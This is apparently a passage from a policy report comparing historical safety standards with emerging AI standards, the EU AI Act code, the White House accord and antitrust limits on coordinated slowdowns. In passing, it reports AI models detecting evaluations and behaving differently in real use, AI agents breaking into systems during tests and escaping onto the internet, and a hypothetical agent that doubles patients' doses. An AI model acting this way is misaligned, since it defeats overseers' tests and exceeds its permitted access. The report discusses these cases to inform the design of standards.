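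Who is harmed may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and can kill its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary code may help companies do what is already in their interest but achieve little where it is not, which fits Cihon's view that pollution standards need enforcement. Some AI accidents mostly harm the developer, such as an agent deleting the developer's files, and others mostly harm someone else, such as an agent doubling a patient's dose.

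### Certified safety management and workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001, an international standard since replaced by ISO 45001, specified how employers should organise their safety work. It required procedures for finding and correcting hazards but set no maximum injury rate. An outside auditor certified each workplace.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated its benefit. The researchers therefore matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certification reduced all injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.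 For example, if injuries fell from 5 to 4.5 per 100 workers in the uncertified group, a 20% effect would mean that they fell from 5 to 3.6 in the certified group.

Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups. A new manager who cares about safety may both seek a certificate and replace dangerous machines. The study's estimate of the standard's effect would then include some of the effect of replacing the machines. Employers also report injuries themselves, and certification could change how they report them.

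In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) also found that safety improved after certification in a sample of 211 manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. Many AI systems fit that description. But among three certified companies in Iran, safety improved after certification at only one.

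Reducing injuries by a fifth is worthwhile, but these injuries are frequent and mostly moderate. Injury rates don't show whether the same procedures would do much more or much less to prevent a rare disaster.

### Self-driving cars under one reporting rule

Automated driving is the only case here where the product is itself an AI system. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated systems, but not how far their cars drive. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that there is therefore no common way to compare companies' safety claims.

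Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage voluntarily. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the company's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places between 2021 and 2024. The study counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million.

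To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records and about a quarter of the reported crashes, which had happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, or were not really crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police, and only 22% passed. The results still varied by city. The company's vehicles had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. If one company's advantage over human drivers varies this much between American cities, a difference between two companies in different countries could come largely from the streets and the local drivers.

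Other companies can't yet be compared in this way. Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to count and Zoox had ten, but risk can't be estimated from those totals without mileage. Even with mileage, a small company would have driven too little for a reliable comparison. After a million miles without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per million at the usual 95% confidence level, more than twice Waymo's rate.

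Companies also fill in the same form differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo records a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise records a remote one. A search for crashes between 2021 and 2024 with no operator returns 456, of which 455 are Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576 and other companies' share to 21%. NHTSA has had to correct reports in which companies confused fully automated systems with driver assistance.

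Damage is just as hard to compare. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Companies often tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving by itself, even with little damage, so using towing to measure severity, a standard method for ordinary cars, makes robotaxi crashes look worse. About half of the driverless cars in these crashes had no passenger to injure, which makes the crashes look less severe and accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in injuries between crashes of automated and human-driven cars.

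Mismatched data can also produce a plausible rate that means little. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents by 23.4 million autonomous test miles in California and gets 1.67 per million miles, close to the national rate for human drivers of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But the paper warns that the incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the miles come only from California.

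The reporting formats proposed in Section 6 could repeat the problems of the American one. A single compulsory form gave researchers far more data than they would otherwise have had, but it did not produce comparable accident rates, because it did not record exposure and let companies interpret some fields for themselves.

### The United Nations rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. They require an audited safety management system, credible tests, monitoring after sale, and a device that records safety data. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the approach as safety assurance, in which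 the manufacturer presents a safety case (see Section 1) instead of meeting a single numerical target.

The forum put identical rules into two treaties with different effects. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a vehicle that one country approves can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada, which are not parties to it, voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Under that agreement, each country has to implement the rules through its own laws.

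Neither set has a track record yet. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft, Regulation 185. The parties will adopt it unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it should take effect in late January 2027. The United States is updating voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

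Mutual recognition could recreate part of the problem with ship flags. If one approval lets a manufacturer sell in dozens of markets, the manufacturer has a reason to look for the least demanding authority, as some shipowners look for a lenient register. The rules leave authorities some room to differ. A British paper on Regulation 185 lists requirements without matching instructions for assessing them. In October the forum started a workshop where authorities can compare how they interpret the rules, which should help.

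The available data do not allow a fair comparison between countries. ETSC's *The USA is collecting data on crashes involving ADAS systems*, an undated opinion piece by a European road-safety group, criticized the EU for having no equivalent of the American reporting rule. In China, The Star's *How safe are driverless cars in China?* (2024) described far less public and official scrutiny of crashes than in the United States. To find out whether the new rules reduce crashes, countries would have to start recording mileage and crashes in the same way before the rules take effect.

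Crash rates would still miss some failures. On 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan at about the same time. AutoTechInsight's *Baidu robo-taxi system failure in Wuhan, China disrupts traffic, raises safety concerns* attributes the stoppage to a system malfunction. Bamboo Works' *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis* reports that China then paused its robotaxi programme. Even strict tests of one car at a time are unlikely to reveal what happens when a system that the whole fleet depends on fails.

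### Conditions for success, and whether AI meets them

The standards differed in who checked compliance and what happened to those that failed:

| Standard | Outside check | Consequence of failing | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship safety treaties | Port inspectors | Detention in port | Measurable for the worst accidents |
| Aviation standards | ICAO and foreign regulators | No new routes to the United States | Hard to separate from better aircraft |
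| Boiler codes | Government and insurance inspectors | Loss of permission to operate, or of insurance | Far fewer explosions, partly for other reasons |
| Responsible Care in its early years | None required | None specified | More pollution, but fewer accidents |
| OHSAS 18001 | Private auditors | Loss of the certificate | About 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |

Outside checks and penalties usually accompany better results, but the accident figures for Responsible Care are an exception. The five industries differ in too many ways to establish that any one condition is necessary. The conditions are more useful as a list of what AI standards would need to have or replace.

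A sunken ship or a burst boiler is easy to notice and count, while some of the AI break-ins went unnoticed for months. AI standards would therefore have to start with logs and someone to search them. When accidents are rare, people can count near misses instead, if near misses predict accidents. The European Commission tested following distance as a measure of danger on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Given one crash and one normal drive, the measure would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. No measure of AI agents' behaviour has had a comparable test against real accidents.

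Inspection works better when inspectors can test for the causes of accidents. The 1838 boiler law provided for inspectors, but they had no useful test. Later inspectors could raise the pressure above its normal level and see whether the boiler held. Japan has pointed out that this kind of testing is difficult for cars in which a single AI model handles everything from seeing the road to steering. Engineers can struggle to reproduce such a system's mistakes or find their causes after a crash. The same is true of most AI agents, so a standard may have to limit the harm a mistake can do, for example by capping the dose an agent can order.

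**Testing in real use.** Unlike boilers, AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected emissions tests and polluted far more on the road, until outside researchers exposed this in 2015. The remedy was to measure emissions on real roads as well as in the laboratory. OpenAI has similarly compared its own models' behaviour in tests and in real use (see Section 5), but outsiders would need data held by the company to repeat the comparison.

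**The penalty has to be hard to escape.** Port inspection works because ships have to enter ports to be useful. A country has similar power over AI products because it controls access to its market, but it has much less power over a model that a company only uses or tests internally in another country, as in most of the break-ins. The penalty also has to apply where the danger comes from, which in a weakest-link problem may be the one country that refuses to join.

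AI seems to differ most from the older industries in how often the product changes, and safety rules need to keep up. A ship changes little between annual inspections, but a developer may update a model every two weeks. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, a year of 26 updates has about a 23% chance of introducing at least one, and a yearly inspection would find it months late on average.

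Unlike shipowners, developers can run the same safety tests on every update automatically and send a repair to every copy of the model within hours. A standard could require those tests before each update and reserve full outside inspections for larger changes. Deciding which changes count as large is hard, because a small adjustment to a model's training can alter its behaviour in ways that the old tests do not cover.

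The forum behind the UN vehicle rules is discussing a Dutch proposal to audit how a manufacturer handles its data, model development, changes and monitoring, so that authorities would not have to approve every update to an AI model. Manufacturers could then change their products quickly without waiting for new rules. But the standard would resemble OHSAS 18001, which certifies an organisation's procedures rather than what it produces, so an auditor could approve a manufacturer's procedures while a faulty update is already on the road.

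## Common AI standards in use or in preparation, and the objections to them

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites a dataset of more than 1,400 standards on AI or related subjects. Most of the main AI standards, like the workplace standard in Section 7, set out how companies should organise their safety work, but few set a level of safety that a system must reach.

### What countries could share

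Countries can share a standard without having identical rules. Under a common minimum, every country must reach a certain level and may go beyond it. A common test method sets how testing is done, while each country chooses its own pass mark. Identical rules set both the test method and the pass mark. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. This could mean any of the three arrangements, so two people who both support interoperability may want quite different things.

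Take the hospital agent from Section 1, which doubles a dose in 5% of long orders. Country A requires 50 trial runs, Country B one, and a third country, C, requires 20. This is each country's chance of finding the fault:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 92% | 5% | 64% |
| Common minimum of ten runs | 92% | 40% | 64% |
| Identical rule of ten runs | 40% | 40% | 40% |

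The common minimum helps Country B and leaves the others no worse off, provided they keep their stricter rules. An identical rule at the same level would more than halve Country A's chance of finding the fault. A common test method alone would not change the first row. But if it required testers to report the number of runs, a hospital manager could see that Country B's perfect score came from a single run.

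### International standards for managing and testing AI

The best-known AI standard is probably ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A company that follows it must have an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess risks and effects, and audit itself regularly. An outside auditor can certify the company, but certification is voluntary and the company pays for the audit. The standard sets no limit on errors, so a certified company could in principle sell the hospital agent if it had recorded the doubled doses and judged them acceptable by its own criteria.

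A separate series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers testing. An overview published in November 2025 applies existing software-testing standards to AI and has testers choose their methods according to the system's risks (ISO, 2025). A part on verification and validation, which includes simulation and formal methods, reached a final draft in 2026 (ISO, 2026). In April 2025, ISO listed the part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as an early-stage project.

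The newest part is also the most relevant to the problem of tests whose results can't be compared. In April 2026 Singapore proposed a standard with consistent methods for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026). A standard that lets testers choose their own methods would still allow results like those in Section 5, where government teams gave one model three different scores on the same reading test. Singapore's proposal could prevent this if the final text specifies the instructions, worked examples and number of attempts.

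### European standards for the AI Act

The European standards have more legal force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each one against the AI Act and can then cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a company following a cited standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. The first, EN 18286, specifies how makers of high-risk systems in any sector should run a quality management system, including how to document a product and control changes to it over its life (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026, with legal effect from 14 October.

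Most of the others are unfinished. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 documents from the committee as published and 35 as in development. The published ones include reports that set no requirements and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which matters more for accidents, went out for comment as a draft in May. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, also went out for comment in May and is planned for publication in January 2027.

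Makers of most high-risk systems will check their own compliance. The hospital agent would need an outside check only if it came under a product law that requires one, such as the EU's rules on medical devices.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

These standards cover high-risk systems, not frontier models as such. Developers of frontier models have a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the AI Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

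That chapter covers models with systemic risk. A developer must write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and report to the EU's AI Office before it releases a model. It must assess at least four risks: biological, chemical and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It must also bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

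The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

The code sets a common process but no common minimum level of safety, because developers choose their own risk thresholds. Two companies could both comply while accepting quite different chances of an accident. Incident reports go to the AI Office, so other developers learn from them only if the office passes on the lessons.

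### American guidance and the Frontier Model Forum

CAISI, the US testing centre described in Section 4, also writes voluntary guidance. In January 2026 it issued a draft on how to choose and run automated benchmark tests and report the results, and in February it started an initiative on standards for AI agents. According to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

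Published guidance on testing would be especially useful in the United States, where the government's testing framework remains secret. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its technical reports describe how members test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and apply safeguards, but nobody checks whether members follow them. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI could have used this kind of arrangement to warn other developers in May 2026, when its agents first got onto the internet, but it apparently did not tell them until July.

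| Instrument | Who checks | Pathway it could affect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditors that companies hire | Competitive pressure, if customers demand certificates | No limit on errors |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Nobody, unless a law or contract cites it | Incomparable tests | Overview leaves the choice of method to testers |
| European standards | Mostly the maker, overseen by national authorities | Competitive pressure; movement to lax countries within the EU | Most still in draft |
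| EU code | AI Office | Competitive pressure; lessons that do not spread | Developers set their own thresholds |
| CAISI guidance | Nobody | Incomparable tests | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Nobody | Lessons that do not spread | Depends on members volunteering bad news |

### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, on 29 September 2026. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control and audit:

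1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

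The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

Several executives attended the meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon build their own models and rent computing power to other developers, so the accord has a sizeable gap without their signatures.

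People on the signatories' side disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials on 4 October. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories met officials again on 3 December and set the dates described in Section 4 for hiring auditors and adopting minimum internal standards. CNA reported that each company also aims to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The internal standards are due the same day, so the committees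 may have little compliance to review the first time.

The accord gives auditors no common test, so six companies could satisfy it with six different sets of controls, as long as an auditor finds that each set works as its company intended. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, developers under a similar safety requirement use all their remaining computing power to race.

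State laws may do more to make the audits comparable. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California is creating a process to validate AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, includes evaluation by independent bodies.

### Antitrust limits on safety cooperation

The accord's promise of regular meetings could create a legal problem. America's main antitrust law, the Sherman Act, bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as a joint cut in output. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like such a restraint.

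In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down until safety research caught up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Nine days later, the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported an antitrust suit claiming that the companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paid subscribers.

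The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Similar reasoning would probably allow OpenAI to warn its rivals about a flaw in a software service. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates.

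A standard that forbids releasing a model until it passes a test falls between these cases, because it can delay products without anyone agreeing on a date. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, from the French technology site Clubic, quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies should have presented their plans this way, with joint safety protocols first and slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further and argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful.

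Current and former officials are mostly sceptical that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the two to keep rivals out. Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so his view may have some influence on its report. Jonathan Kanter, who once ran the antitrust division, said that genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large developers' request for an exemption a ruse.

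The companies do not all want the same thing either. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Those talks seemed to concern safety work, so his answer does not settle whether a general slowdown would need one. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether coordinated delays needed special protection.

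A narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. It has reportedly become part of the annual defence bill. The protection would help companies learn from each other but would not cover an agreement on speed. The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects some joint projects, mainly by limiting damages.

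Antitrust law therefore makes it easiest for developers to share warnings and test methods, and hardest for them to agree on speed, the measure with the largest effect in Gan's model. A government can avoid this problem by passing a law, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with their rivals.

### Market access that depends on tests

Governments could also make access to their markets conditional on testing and audits. The EU already has some of this power, since the Commission can restrict a model's access to the 27-member market. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader version, in which an international organisation would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and could stop exporting specialised computer hardware to them.

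Countries have more power over developers if they combine their markets. Suppose a developer earns €400 million a year in each of five countries, and passing a demanding test costs €600 million a year, including the cost of delays to its products. If each country requires its own test, the developer does best to leave all five. If they accept one shared test, it pays €600 million to keep €2 billion and has a strong reason to comply. The countries can still have different laws on everything else. The example assumes that the five tests have no work in common, so the real gain from sharing would be smaller.

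This plan has weaknesses. Customers in the five countries may turn to a less safe product if the developer leaves anyway, and the developer's home government may retaliate with tariffs. Market access also gives little control over models that a company uses only internally, as Section 7 noted.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would seek agreement on one set of global principles and standards for AI, as diena.lt's *JK pirmininkaujant G20 bus dirbama prie DI saugumo standartų* reported. Leaders would agree the resulting "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

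10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

These aims don't yet cover what a test would contain or what would happen to a developer that failed it. Britain's AI Security Institute has promised details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026.

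Politics may be the larger obstacle. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham would need both American and Chinese consent for a global agreement, according to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. One person familiar with the British discussions therefore suggested something close to a "coalition of the willing".

A coalition without the United States and China would leave out about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the United Nations estimate in Section 4. It could do little about a developer outside the coalition that does not offer its models in member countries. It could still combine its members' markets, though none of the four aims mentions market access. It could also start sharing incident reports without waiting for either country.

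### Standards are slow

The Commission asked for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026, according to the Council of the European Union. The first standard came out in July 2026, more than three years after the request. A developer that updates its model every two weeks would have released about 80 updates in that time.

Late standards can also delay binding rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The wait for a common standard left people without a legal protection they would otherwise have had.

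Standards bodies can work faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that skips the final vote on a draft if the consultation goes well. The committee then deals with comments in the next version, so the first one may contain known flaws. It may be better to put only slow-changing matters, such as the definition of an incident, in a formal standard and let a smaller technical body replace the test tasks as often as necessary.

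### Consensus settles on a low minimum

If every country has to agree, the most reluctant one can keep the standard low. But even a weak minimum can help. In the table above, a minimum of ten runs raised Country B's chance of finding the fault from 5% to 40%. A low minimum does harm mainly when it replaces stricter rules or when companies treat it as a target, as people did in the trust game in Section 3.

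The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they worked together on technology to cut emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official quoted by Clubic, thinks AI companies could face similar accusations if they agreed not to adopt safety measures. A common standard can reduce the danger that companies will do no more than the minimum by requiring them to publish their scores, not just whether they passed, so that customers can see which companies do better.

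### Large companies write the standards

Writing standards takes years of expert time, which large companies can pay for more easily than anyone else. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event, the European Trade Union Confederation said that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. The 34 national bodies vote, and the confederation doesn't have an expert to send to each one. The European Ombudsman has received a complaint about the openness of the process and the diversity of the committee's experts.

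Large companies can use this position to write rules that only they can afford to follow. The position paper *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) calls for open standards with cheap ways to comply. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, asks for funding and simpler access for small firms, unions and civil society.

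Funding would help outsiders attend, but they would still know less than the companies about how frontier models fail, so excluding developers would make the standards worse. Developers could reasonably help design the tests while someone else chooses the pass mark. The White House accord does not provide for this, because the companies that must meet its standards also write them.

### Certificates can replace real safety

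Certification may lead buyers to stop asking questions and companies to focus on passing the audit. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a year before the first of the break-ins in its tests. This one case can't show whether certification helped, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. The workplace injury figures in Section 7 suggest that certified procedures can have some value.

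The usual reply is to test the product as well as the procedures. Wasi and colleagues make this distinction and propose a machine-readable label for each AI system, like the ingredient list on food. But their label covers bias, energy use and the origin of the training data, none of which would show that an agent doubles doses. To help prevent accidents, the label would also need to include error rates in realistic use and the number of runs used to measure them.

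### Early rules can fix immature methods

A test standard written for the chatbots of 2023 would probably not have covered a thousand agents leaving each other messages. Once laws and contracts cite a standard, companies that have paid to meet it may resist a better one.

Wasi and colleagues recommend standards in numbered versions, with parts that committees can replace separately. This makes the standards easier to correct, but a score under version 3 may not be comparable with one under version 2. To compare scores, testers would have to run both versions on some of the same models for a while, which costs money.

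*Aiming for AI Interoperability* studied earlier efforts in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the internet, and recommends, among other lessons, establishing definitions and measurement standards early. That advice seems sound for terms such as "incident" or "attempt", which people need to define before they can compare anything. Setting a pass mark early is much riskier when nobody has measured how the test relates to real accidents.

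### A shared method can spread a shared error

Countries that all rely on one test will all miss the same faults, as Section 4 described. They can avoid this by treating the shared test as a minimum and adding tests of their own. Suppose, as in that section, that each test misses a certain fault 20% of the time and that the tests fail independently. A country that adds one test to the common one misses the fault 4% of the time. If two countries add different tests and share their results, the three tests together miss it only 0.8% of the time.

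These figures are optimistic because testers who read the same papers tend to overlook the same things. The extra tests also reduce the savings that made a common test attractive. Still, the shared part would keep results comparable, unlike entirely separate tests.

Choi and colleagues link similar products to pressure to release early, which is a greater concern for shared designs than for shared tests.

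### Separate national trials may teach more

A single global rule would prevent people from comparing the results of different countries' rules. But that comparison only works if the countries measure accidents in the same way, so this objection applies more to identical rules than to common definitions and test methods.

It is difficult to test AI safety rules by comparing states with different rules, because developers mostly sell the same models in all of them. Illinois requires safety audits and many other states do not, but if an audit in Illinois leads a company to fix a fault, users in Ohio benefit too. A comparison of the two states could therefore find no difference even if the audits work very well.

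Comparing companies would avoid this problem. Researchers could track serious incidents per million test runs at the six companies that signed the accord, before and after their auditors start work, and compare the change with that at Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign. Eight companies are too few for a firm answer, and those that signed may differ from those that did not. Even this rough comparison requires all eight to count incidents and test runs in the same way.
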